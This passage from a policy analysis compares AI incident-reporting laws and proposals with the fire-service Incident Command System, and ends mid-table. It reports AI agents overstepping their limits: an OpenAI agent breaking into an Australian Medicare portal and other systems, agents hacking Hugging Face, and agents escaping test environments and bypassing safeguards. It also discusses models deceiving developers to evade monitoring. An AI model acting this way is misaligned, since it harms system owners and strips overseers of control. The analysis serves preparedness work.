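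The threshold comes from California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
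- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

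Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which helped found FIRESCOPE and still hosts it. But the reporting portal is on the page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the reports go to a different part of the office from the one that works with fire departments.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. A fire command that writes a new action plan every 12 or 24 hours would write 15 to 30 plans in that time. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, but the urgent notice does not have to go to Cal OES. The developer must tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer would have to decide whether that means the FBI, the city police or someone else.

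Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, think the 24-hour rule lets the state respond quickly. That depends on the chosen authority passing on the report. The rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require someone to have been harmed. Only the fourth, deception of the developer, can produce a warning before anyone is hurt.

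The developer's report to Cal OES contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include the actions taken so far or the resources present, both of which a fire commander records on an ICS 201 form.

Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with revenues above $500 million. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority of a serious danger.

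*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review, describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, so it would be unfair to judge the law purely as an emergency plan. The review lists the sorting of incident reports among the choices California still has to make. The legislature also wrote that timely reporting would let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", but it gave the government no new means of responding.

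Other places have chosen different deadlines:

| Place | Main rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | 72 hours |
| European Union | AI Act and its Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| China | 2023 rules on generative AI | Prompt reporting of unlawful content and misuse |

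The European code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show that it meets the AI Act's binding duties in some other way. Zhang and colleagues give the shortest reporting deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to a November 2025 comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The company must describe the chain of events, the root cause and what it has done to correct the problem.

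European authorities would therefore learn a good deal more than Cal OES, though they would learn much of it after the emergency. A company operating in all four places might have to work out four deadlines for one event while its engineers were still trying to stop it.

### Who decides what to do

In all of these places, the developer makes the first decisions. Only the developer can make some of them, such as withdrawing a model from its own service or replacing it with an earlier version.

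SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Each company writes its own plan, so two developers can both comply and still have different roles, thresholds and names for the same job, as California's fire departments did in 1970.

Some companies have gone further in their own planning. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had response leads, staff on call and the ability to roll back a model worldwide. It had used the rollback after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a formal emergency plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and at least one full live drill in the previous year. It also said it had government contacts it could reach within 24 hours. These are the companies' own answers to a survey, and Z.ai's answers read like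 a list of options the survey supplied.

The fullest use of the title comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) includes an example table of who does what:

| Task | Who is accountable | Incident commander's part |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring an incident | Incident commander | Makes the decision |
| Taking a model offline | Incident commander | Makes the decision |
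| Technical investigation | AI engineer | Gives advice |
| Statements to the public | Legal and compliance staff | Gives advice |
| Final report | Incident commander | Answers for it |

This commander has less power than a fire commander, who approves the whole plan. But the table specifies in advance who may switch off a profitable product, probably the decision most likely to cause an argument. The table applies only within one organisation. If an escaped agent broke into another company's systems, that company would have its own commander or none, and the framework does not link the two organisations.

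Japan's government has also produced guidance for single organisations. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates an AI system on how well its operators can see what it is doing and how precisely they can limit it. Operators who can see a fault but cannot intervene have to watch it continue, while those who can intervene but do not know the cause may shut down far more than they need to. It is best to have both abilities. A hospital, for example, could then suspend one faulty scheduling agent and leave the rest of its software running.

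The institute also suggests that an AI system could eventually judge the cause and extent of an incident. This might help when events move faster than people can follow, but responders would then depend on a second AI system when they had reason to distrust the first.

### Who can order a company to act

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to direct a developer's response or shut down a model. Governments have general emergency powers that might apply, but none seems to have used them on an AI developer.

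California is considering new AI safety rules, none of which is law yet. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the rules in September, after alarm over rogue AI incidents, and revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The state's recommendations followed on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they would require companies to have verified ways of containing and shutting down their models, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and widen the duty to report incidents. Outside experts advised on the recommendations, and the drafters also consulted Cal OES.

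The European Commission already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026). These powers would work better against a company that refused to fix a problem than against a system that had escaped its developer's control. The Next Web also reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests inside a developer's laboratory. If they are right, the Commission could have least power over an agent that escaped during a test.

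The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves".

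Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Auditors and safety teams could prevent some emergencies, but the reported terms do not put anyone in charge of responding to one.

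### China's emergency system

China has gone furthest in treating AI as a matter for its ordinary emergency services. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area needing monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues describe the wider emergency response system as well established, with defined responsibilities and ways to move resources quickly. The country's emergency response law divides the work into four phases: preparation, early warning, response and recovery.

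A national standards committee, TC260, applied the same phases to AI in guidelines issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they cover both attacks using AI and tampering with models. Under the guidelines, companies that provide generative AI services should prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly when an incident occurs, and review their performance afterwards.

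The guidelines give Chinese companies a common set of phases and severity levels that cover the response as well as the report, which the Californian law lacks. But they are advisory and leave the technical work to the provider. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for a catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They propose that developers commit in advance to particular safety measures that would apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so it would not settle who leads once an emergency has begun.

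### Who coordinates across borders

An escaped agent can reach computers in another country in seconds, but under the reporting laws, reports go mainly to the developer's regulators. Australia's government, for example, learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

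After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack. To do more, it would need people at each end who could get a company to act, and it is unclear who they would be.

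Most countries are less prepared. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries using information published by the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in emergency response, in learning from past incidents, and in exchanging information and holding exercises across borders. The assessment will miss secret plans, but these are of limited use to foreign responders who haven't seen them.

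### Proposals for what happens after the report

The most detailed proposal for a government role comes from Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The proposal works in stages:

1. Before releasing a model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without security training to find and exploit software flaws.
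2. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody has suffered harm.
3. The developer tells a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest.
4. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency containment.
5. The agency investigates, with some access to the inside of the model, and can then require all relevant developers to improve their security.

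The definition of an incident is clever because it uses the developer's own assurances to determine when one has occurred. But it also gives developers a reason to write vague claims, which are harder to weaken. The regime covers models already in public use, so an agent that escaped from an internal test would fall outside it, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write their cases earlier. The agency would be the closest to a commander in any of these proposals, but Ortega does not choose which agency it should be.

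*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, focuses more on what has to be in place first. It found no shared framework for analysing these incidents and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on signs to look for, that developers write escalation procedures and train with them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. Several governments have since introduced some kind of reporting duty, but there has been less progress on a shared definition.

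For the worst cases, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts incidents into three classes of severity and matches each to stronger and more costly measures. For an accidental loss of control, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. If a system is deliberately resisting control, he proposes planned steps that officials authorise one at a time. He also separates containing a system from removing the threat, because lifting containment too early would restart the emergency.

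The plan begins once people know they have lost control, and leaves detecting and confirming the loss to others. That is a large gap, because the strongest measures would themselves do serious damage, so officials would want to be sure before using them.

### When a company should call for help

Even a good response plan is useless if nobody activates it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a test for when an incident needs an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

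1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Has a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, have its weights been stolen, or has the developer lost control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that responders should assess them together?
5. What harm has it done, and how severe is the harm?
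6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Depending on the answers, countries do one of three things: coordinate a response, share information or offer support, or take no international action. Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents. It assigned five to a coordinated response and two to an alert, and discarded the other three. The one example of loss of control, in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy, led only to an alert. The discarded incidents included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Because the same team wrote the test and chose the incidents, the trial is better evidence of where the questions are hard to answer than of how often the answers are right.

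Their criticism of existing laws is more persuasive. A developer may be able to see that someone has stolen a model's weights, but not what the thief does with them. If the duty to report begins only when someone is hurt, the developer may never know that it has begun. Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53's definition for whistleblower protection, which also counts property damage. The definition for mandatory reports excludes property damage caused with stolen weights, so the problem is worse than they suggest. They add that the law applies to single incidents and can miss a large harm made up of many small ones.

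Information is also scattered. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that left no sign in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, worries more about too much reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, which is voluntary and continuous; reporting, which is formal notice to an authority after a particular event; and response, which is containing the incident and recovering from it. The forum thinks near misses usually belong in voluntary sharing, because a broad duty to report would make serious cases harder to spot and make companies afraid to share anything.

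The forum's members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum says that members have improved their security as a result, but gives no examples that an outsider could check. These companies also have an obvious interest in a narrow duty to report.

Still, a reporting rule can be precise, as the forum wants, and also apply before harm occurs, as Gomez and colleagues want for some rules. For example, the World Health Organization's regulations clearly require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. A duty to report every theft of a frontier model's weights would work in the same way.

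The forum also warns that a duty to report incidents does not create the ability to respond to them. It recommends building that ability at the same time, with designated staff and clear procedures. Cal OES has a portal, but that does not mean it has people who could act on an urgent report.

### One incident under seven definitions

California's fire agencies could misunderstand each other over the word "tanker". AI responders could have the same trouble with "incident" and "loss of control". Suppose an agent escapes from an internal test, breaks into another company's computers and copies some files. Its developer stops it the next day, and nobody is hurt. Responders might disagree about whether either term applies.

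| Source | What counts | Would this case? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| EU code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Probably, if the research exemption does not apply |
| Ortega | An event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Not unless the regime also covered internal tests |
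| Gomez and colleagues | Among other things, any loss of control by the developer | Yes, and at once |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unexpected behaviour that breaks safety or ethical standards and exceeds acceptable risk | Probably |
| Somani and colleagues | Failed oversight of an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results | Perhaps |
| Gruetzemacher | Nobody controls the system, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |

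Some of this variation is reasonable, since Gruetzemacher is planning for catastrophes and does not need to include a burglary that ended the next day. But someone who telephones another country to report a "loss of control" could mean anything from an agent that misbehaved for an afternoon to a threat to human survival. ICS solves a similar problem by giving equipment a type as well as a name. China's four severity levels and Gruetzemacher's three classes are attempts at this, but they do not match.

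### Who names a commander

Set side by side, the frameworks differ most in how far they go beyond the first notice:

| Framework | Who leads the response | What different organisations would share | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | A legal definition and a portal | Notification |
| EU code | The developer | Deadlines and the contents of reports | Notification and follow-up reports |
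| Chinese guidelines | The service provider | Categories, severity levels and phases | Recovery and review |
| Somani and colleagues | No single leader in the main recommendations | A definition, once agreed | Containment |
| Ortega | A government agency, for containment | A rule for what counts as an incident | Compulsory security changes |
| Gomez and colleagues | Nobody | Eight questions and a severity scale | The decision to escalate |
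| Gruetzemacher | No named commander | Three severity classes | Recovery |
| Frontier Model Forum | The affected developer | Categories of information to share | General advice on response |
| Coalition for Secure AI | An incident commander in each organisation | An example set of roles | Final report |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | The organisation using the system | Defined terms | Recovery |

In this group, only the Coalition for Secure AI names an incident commander, and that commander works for one organisation. Ortega comes closest to describing a leader for several organisations.

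ICS does not seem to be among the models these frameworks cite. Ortega borrows from nuclear power, aviation and biological research, and Gomez and colleagues from public health, finance and aviation. The Coalition for Secure AI and the Japanese institute both build on a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to computer security incidents. The title of incident commander probably reached AI companies through software firms such as Google, which had already adapted it for outages.

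These sources help explain why the AI proposals mostly deal with reporting and correcting faults. Aviation and nuclear regulators are very good at getting companies to report a fault and then making the whole industry correct it. The proposals give less attention to the problem wildfire agencies faced, which was getting many organisations to work together on the same fire at the same time.

### Exercises so far

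CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has run the clearest examples of joint practice. In June 2024 it brought more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. It held another that September at Scale AI's offices in San Francisco. CISA used both exercises to write a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, published in January 2025.

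Z.ai reported a live drill of its own. Gomez and colleagues modelled their trial on tabletop exercises, but researchers used it to test written criteria, and it gave responders no practice. No government or company seems to have published the results of an exercise in which several AI developers and an emergency service had to stop a system that none of them controlled. CISA's two exercises dealt with cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which are a more familiar problem.

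## Could a common command structure be built for AI emergencies?

Developers and governments could build part of a common command structure now. They could probably agree on terms, severity levels and named roles within a year or two, because nobody needs new powers for that. Giving an official the final say over a company, or the power to switch off a model, requires legislation, and doing so across borders may require a treaty.

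No published proposal seems to argue for adapting ICS itself to AI. The arguments for and against doing so are therefore inferences from earlier disasters, except where a named author makes them. The judgements about which side is right are also inferences from those disasters.

### The case for agreeing early

A shared vocabulary takes few resources to establish, and it was among the first things the FIRESCOPE partners agreed on. To agree on one, AI developers and governments would need staff time and some willingness to give up their preferred definitions of "loss of control".

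They could also do this before anyone knows what the emergency will be, because a liaison officer does much the same job whether somebody has stolen a model's weights or an agent has escaped. Responders first used ICS for brush fires and later for oil spills.

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies and governments can't agree on how much prevention is enough, because they disagree about how likely an AI disaster is, but they can still tell one another what they would do if it happened. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups pay to avoid crossing a dangerous climate threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed, because each expects the others to contribute less.

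Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", in which a public authority would keep a library of imagined incidents. For each one, developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps. If a developer's plan relied on a cloud company cutting off a customer within the hour, but the cloud company planned to wait for a court order, both would find out in advance. Nobody has built the registry yet, and filing plans would not give these organisations practice in carrying them out.

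Members of a common structure would also keep their own authority, as agencies did under ICS. A government could join without handing over its regulator's powers, and a developer could join without showing its model to a competitor. This makes agreement easier, but members would be agreeing to less. American counties endorsed NIMS almost unanimously but then used a modified version of it.

### Few real emergencies to practise on

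California's fire services can practise ICS every summer, but even they struggled with it at first. Mengesha points out that organisations in fields such as nuclear safety built trust over decades of working together. AI developers may not be able to learn that way, because incidents could become more severe while leaving less time to respond.

There are now more small incidents to learn from, however. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions agents that have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A developer could use the common roles and forms even when its engineers stop an agent in ten minutes, just as a fire captain takes command of a grass fire.

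Exercises can supply some of the missing practice, as one did for Oklahoma City, but only if people act on the results, which hardly anyone did before Katrina. According to the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, many organisations have tested their cyberattack plans with exercises, but not many have updated them for AI incidents.

The rarity of AI emergencies is therefore a reason to start with small incidents rather than wait, though it also means nobody can yet know which parts of the structure would work in a large one.

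### Rivals with secrets and lawyers

Unlike fire departments, AI companies compete for customers and may lose billions in market value if they admit a mistake. Mengesha expects them to invest too little in joint preparation because they would pay for it while everyone shared the benefit. They may also prefer to be vague about what they would do in a crisis, to leave themselves room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

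During an incident, the company will usually know the most about what happened. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early proposal published to attract criticism, Xiyue (2026) warns that the company will also face commercial and political pressure to settle on a coherent story too soon.

During the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP worked inside the unified command and its competitors sent experts, so rivalry and legal exposure don't always keep companies out of a joint response. But BP also withheld higher estimates of the oil flow from Congress.

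Xiyue would separate the people who hold the evidence from those who judge it and those who act on it:

| Hours after discovery | Main task | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Save logs and record what the model did before interpreting it | The company |
| 6–24 | Check the company's preliminary account | An independent evaluator |
| 24–48 | Decide whether to halt access or warn others | Officials, on expert advice |
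| 48–72 | Tell the public what it needs to know, without details that would help someone repeat the incident | Not assigned |

This division is sensible as long as the evaluator knows enough to challenge the company, which BP's regulator often did not. A command could also follow the Coast Guard reviewers' rule of assuming the worst case until somebody has verified a better estimate.

Neither measure gets a reluctant company to speak up. To do that, a government would have to punish companies for staying silent or promise not to use their early disclosures against them, and either step would require a law.

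### Nobody has settled who is in charge

In an AI emergency, as in Louisiana after Katrina, several bodies could lawfully claim to lead part of the response, such as the developer's government and the governments of countries where the system had done harm.

Unified command exists for such cases, and it works best when each member controls something definite, such as the land on one side of a county line. It can't supply a power that no member has. The House of Commons committee lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. In the United States, California and Congress produced three proposals for emergency powers in one week of November 2026, none of which is law yet. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a website about managing AI risk, criticises the proposals for leaving the triggers undefined and the controls untested.

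Governments could also end up with power but no clear rules for using it. After the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned American developers that their flagship products can be suspended at short notice until Congress acts. A company that fears an arbitrary shutdown has another reason to keep quiet about a problem.

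Only legislation would answer this objection well. The federal coordinator could overrule BP because Congress and federal regulations had granted that authority years earlier. Without such a law, the members of an AI command could work together only as long as they agreed.

### Systems that move faster than the plan

Wildfires have made ICS plans obsolete within hours. An AI agent could make a plan obsolete in seconds, and a response organised around a daily meeting would be far too slow to contain it.

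The daily meeting is one of the easier parts of ICS to drop, as Google and other software companies have shown. The commander can also decide some things beforehand. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes measures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that a developer can take: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use a model, disabling some of its abilities, restricting what customers may use it for and, as a last resort, shutting it down completely. Developers and regulators could agree which of these an engineer on the night shift may take without asking anybody. Crews at the Cedar Fire did something similar when they couldn't get orders and acted on their own to further the commander's aims.

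These measures do little or nothing against a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies may be running on thousands of computers that the developer doesn't control. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Even then, people would have to deal with the results. If an AI system disabled a region's hospitals for a week, ambulance services and health departments would need priorities, supplies and a plan for each shift. ICS is much better suited to that work than to the first few seconds of the emergency.

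### Effects in many countries at once

No incident commander could direct police, cloud companies and regulators in 40 countries, but none would need to if countries coordinated their responses and left command to national authorities. FIRESCOPE's other system, multiagency coordination, is a better model for this than the Incident Command System. Fewer agencies adopted it, so there is less experience to draw on.

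Mengesha mentions two international examples: the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents. Since 2005, humanitarian agencies have also worked in "clusters", with one agency leading the work on shelter, for instance, and another on health. A lead agency can organise the others but can't give them orders.

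Common terms help across borders, as the exchange of wildfire teams between the United States and Australia shows, but these countries have no reason to suspect each other. If one government thinks another has released a harmful agent on purpose, a shared form won't reassure it. Xiyue suggests setting up a technical channel in advance and using it before anyone publicly blames a foreign party. That might at least delay an accusation until somebody has looked at the evidence.

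### Responders whose own AI tools may be compromised

Responders may use AI to read logs, summarise reports and draft plans. If the emergency involves the model they are using, or an attacker has compromised the tool, responders could lose help they depend on or get false information.

Losing access to AI is the more familiar problem, because responders have lost essential tools before. Hurricane Katrina cut off Louisiana's responders from their headquarters and from each other. The best protection is to keep a way of working without AI, with paper forms, a telephone list and staff who have practised handling the first day of an emergency by hand. ICS has an advantage here because its designers expected people to track fire engines with coloured cards.

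False information is harder to deal with. Anyone can tell when a radio is dead, but a compromised assistant could keep producing situation reports that look sensible. The nearest comparison is the low official estimate of the oil flow, which shaped other decisions before anyone corrected it. Responders could use a second model from another developer to check the first, although both might have the same weakness, and people can check a sample of the results. Checking would slow the response when speed mattered.

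Disasters have provided little direct evidence about this problem, so it would have to come from exercises. Organisers could put false reports into the participants' AI tool without warning and see how long it took anyone to notice.

### Which features could transfer now

A feature of ICS can transfer without new law if organisations can adopt it without gaining power over one another. By that test, the features divide fairly clearly:

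| Feature | What it needs | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | Agreement on perhaps a dozen definitions | Yes |
| Severity levels | Agreement, with worked examples | Yes |
| Named roles and a 24-hour contact | An appointment in each organisation | Yes |
| A standard first notice | An agreed form | Yes, but only a law can make a company send it |
| Joint exercises | Time, a host and rules to protect secrets | Yes |
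| Protection for early disclosure | Limits on how officials may use it | Needs law in most places |
| A final say when members disagree | Legal authority over the other members | Needs law |
| Power to order a shutdown | Legal authority, a trigger and a tested procedure | Needs law, or a treaty if the developer is abroad |

Severity levels would need the most care to define. A scale based only on harm would miss a serious escape that did no damage, so it should also include whether anyone still controls the system, how far it has spread and whether one organisation can handle the incident alone. An agent that broke into a foreign computer and then stopped might rank low for harm, but high enough overall that the developer should call someone that day.

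Different organisations need a common title for the person who can make decisions, and a telephone number that reaches that person at any hour. They don't need identical staffs, so a small agency might give one person three roles, as a fire captain does.

The features in the upper part of the table are worth having even without the others, since people who have exercised together will at least know whom to call. But they can't settle a dispute with a developer that refuses to withdraw a profitable model. Governments may also adopt these features, announce that they have a plan and lose interest in the rest.

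### Testing the idea on the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the breach happened while OpenAI was training an internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products.

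OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor in terms of personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog summary of news reports and official documents. The agent had also accessed three other systems.

The portal breach took place between about four and five in the morning. The human response took 95 days to get as far as a conversation between the agency and the company:

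| Step | Date | Time since the step before | Would a common structure have removed the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 days | No |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days | Only if OpenAI followed a deadline |
| Staff see the email | 11 September | About 36 hours | Yes |
| Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days | Some of it |
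| The national cyber coordinator and the prime minister's office hear | About 19 September | 4 days | Most of it |
| Services Australia first contacts OpenAI | 22 September | 3 days | Yes |

The last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

FEMA's tests for a unified command suggest that it would have had three members. The first is Services Australia, which owned the portal. The second is the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who coordinates the Australian government's response to major cyber incidents. The third is OpenAI, which was the responsible party and the only one that could stop its agent and examine the agent's records. The owners of the other three systems would also have had a claim to join, but one representative could have spoken for them.

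The Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber intelligence agency) and the Australian AI Safety Institute could have supplied experts without joining the command. The police would have been harder to include, because the government was looking into whether OpenAI had broken the law, and a company will speak less freely in front of people who may prosecute it. A separate criminal investigation, like the FBI's in Oklahoma City, might have worked.

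OpenAI would probably have taken part. According to Xinhua, Albanese said the company had been very constructive and open once the breach was public. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the breach and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. But nobody in the command seems to have had the kind of power over OpenAI that the Coast Guard had over BP. If OpenAI had refused to hand over its records, the other two members could not have forced it to.

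**What it would have tried to do first.** By the time OpenAI found the breach, there was no attack left to stop. If the command had formed on 12 August, its first objectives might have been these:

1. Make sure that no OpenAI agent still had access to a government system or was trying to get it.
2. Close the weakness in the portal, taking the portal offline if necessary.
3. Preserve the records at OpenAI and on the government's computers.
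4. Find out which other systems the agent had reached, and warn their owners.
5. Establish what data it had taken, and agree on what to tell the public.

The second objective was more urgent than the mild outcome suggests, because a criminal could have found the weakness in the 88 days between the agent using it and Services Australia confirming on 15 September that it existed. The fifth objective would have helped with another problem, since the messages in parliament show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. A joint information system is meant to settle that kind of issue.

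The national coordinator heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. A common structure could not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. OpenAI found it by looking back through billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Better monitoring might have caught the breach sooner.

What happened over the next 29 days depended on OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under ICS, responders record what they know so far on the first form and correct it later. A familiar form and a 24-hour rule might have led OpenAI to write to the agencies in August, but a company worried about its legal position could have ignored both if no law required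 them.

The remaining nine days, about a tenth of the total, passed inside the Australian government, where a common structure would have helped a good deal. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The term was accurate, but a student who had noticed a bug might have used it too. A duty officer who received a message with an agreed label, such as "AI agent intrusion, level 2", would have been less likely to leave it over a weekend. The officer could have told the coordinator within hours and telephoned OpenAI.

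Australia already had a crisis framework for all hazards. The prime minister had endorsed it in September 2024, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Evaluation Report*, which covers an earlier breach at a prescriptions company. Of the federal bodies that assessed themselves for the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), 82 percent said they had an incident response plan. Yet two years before the breach, GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the ANAO had rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations. As with NIMS, an organisation can have a plan without its staff being ready to use it.

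The government asked for a review within days. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet required officials to examine roles, escalation and the duties of AI companies to notify the government and cooperate with it. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but did not publish the findings, so outsiders can't tell how the reviewers divided the blame. The recommendations include considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time and exploring protection for companies that report early. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

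Albanese has also promised a regulator with significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. A reporting law would address the 29 days more directly than any part of ICS would.

### How long agreement might take

FIRESCOPE's partners took four years to agree on common terms, six to eight to adopt the system and ten to use it fully. NIMS took about a year to write, because firefighters had already done most of the design, but the counties were much slower to use it.

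These timelines suggest some rough estimates for AI, counting from the day that serious talks begin:

| Stage | Rough estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
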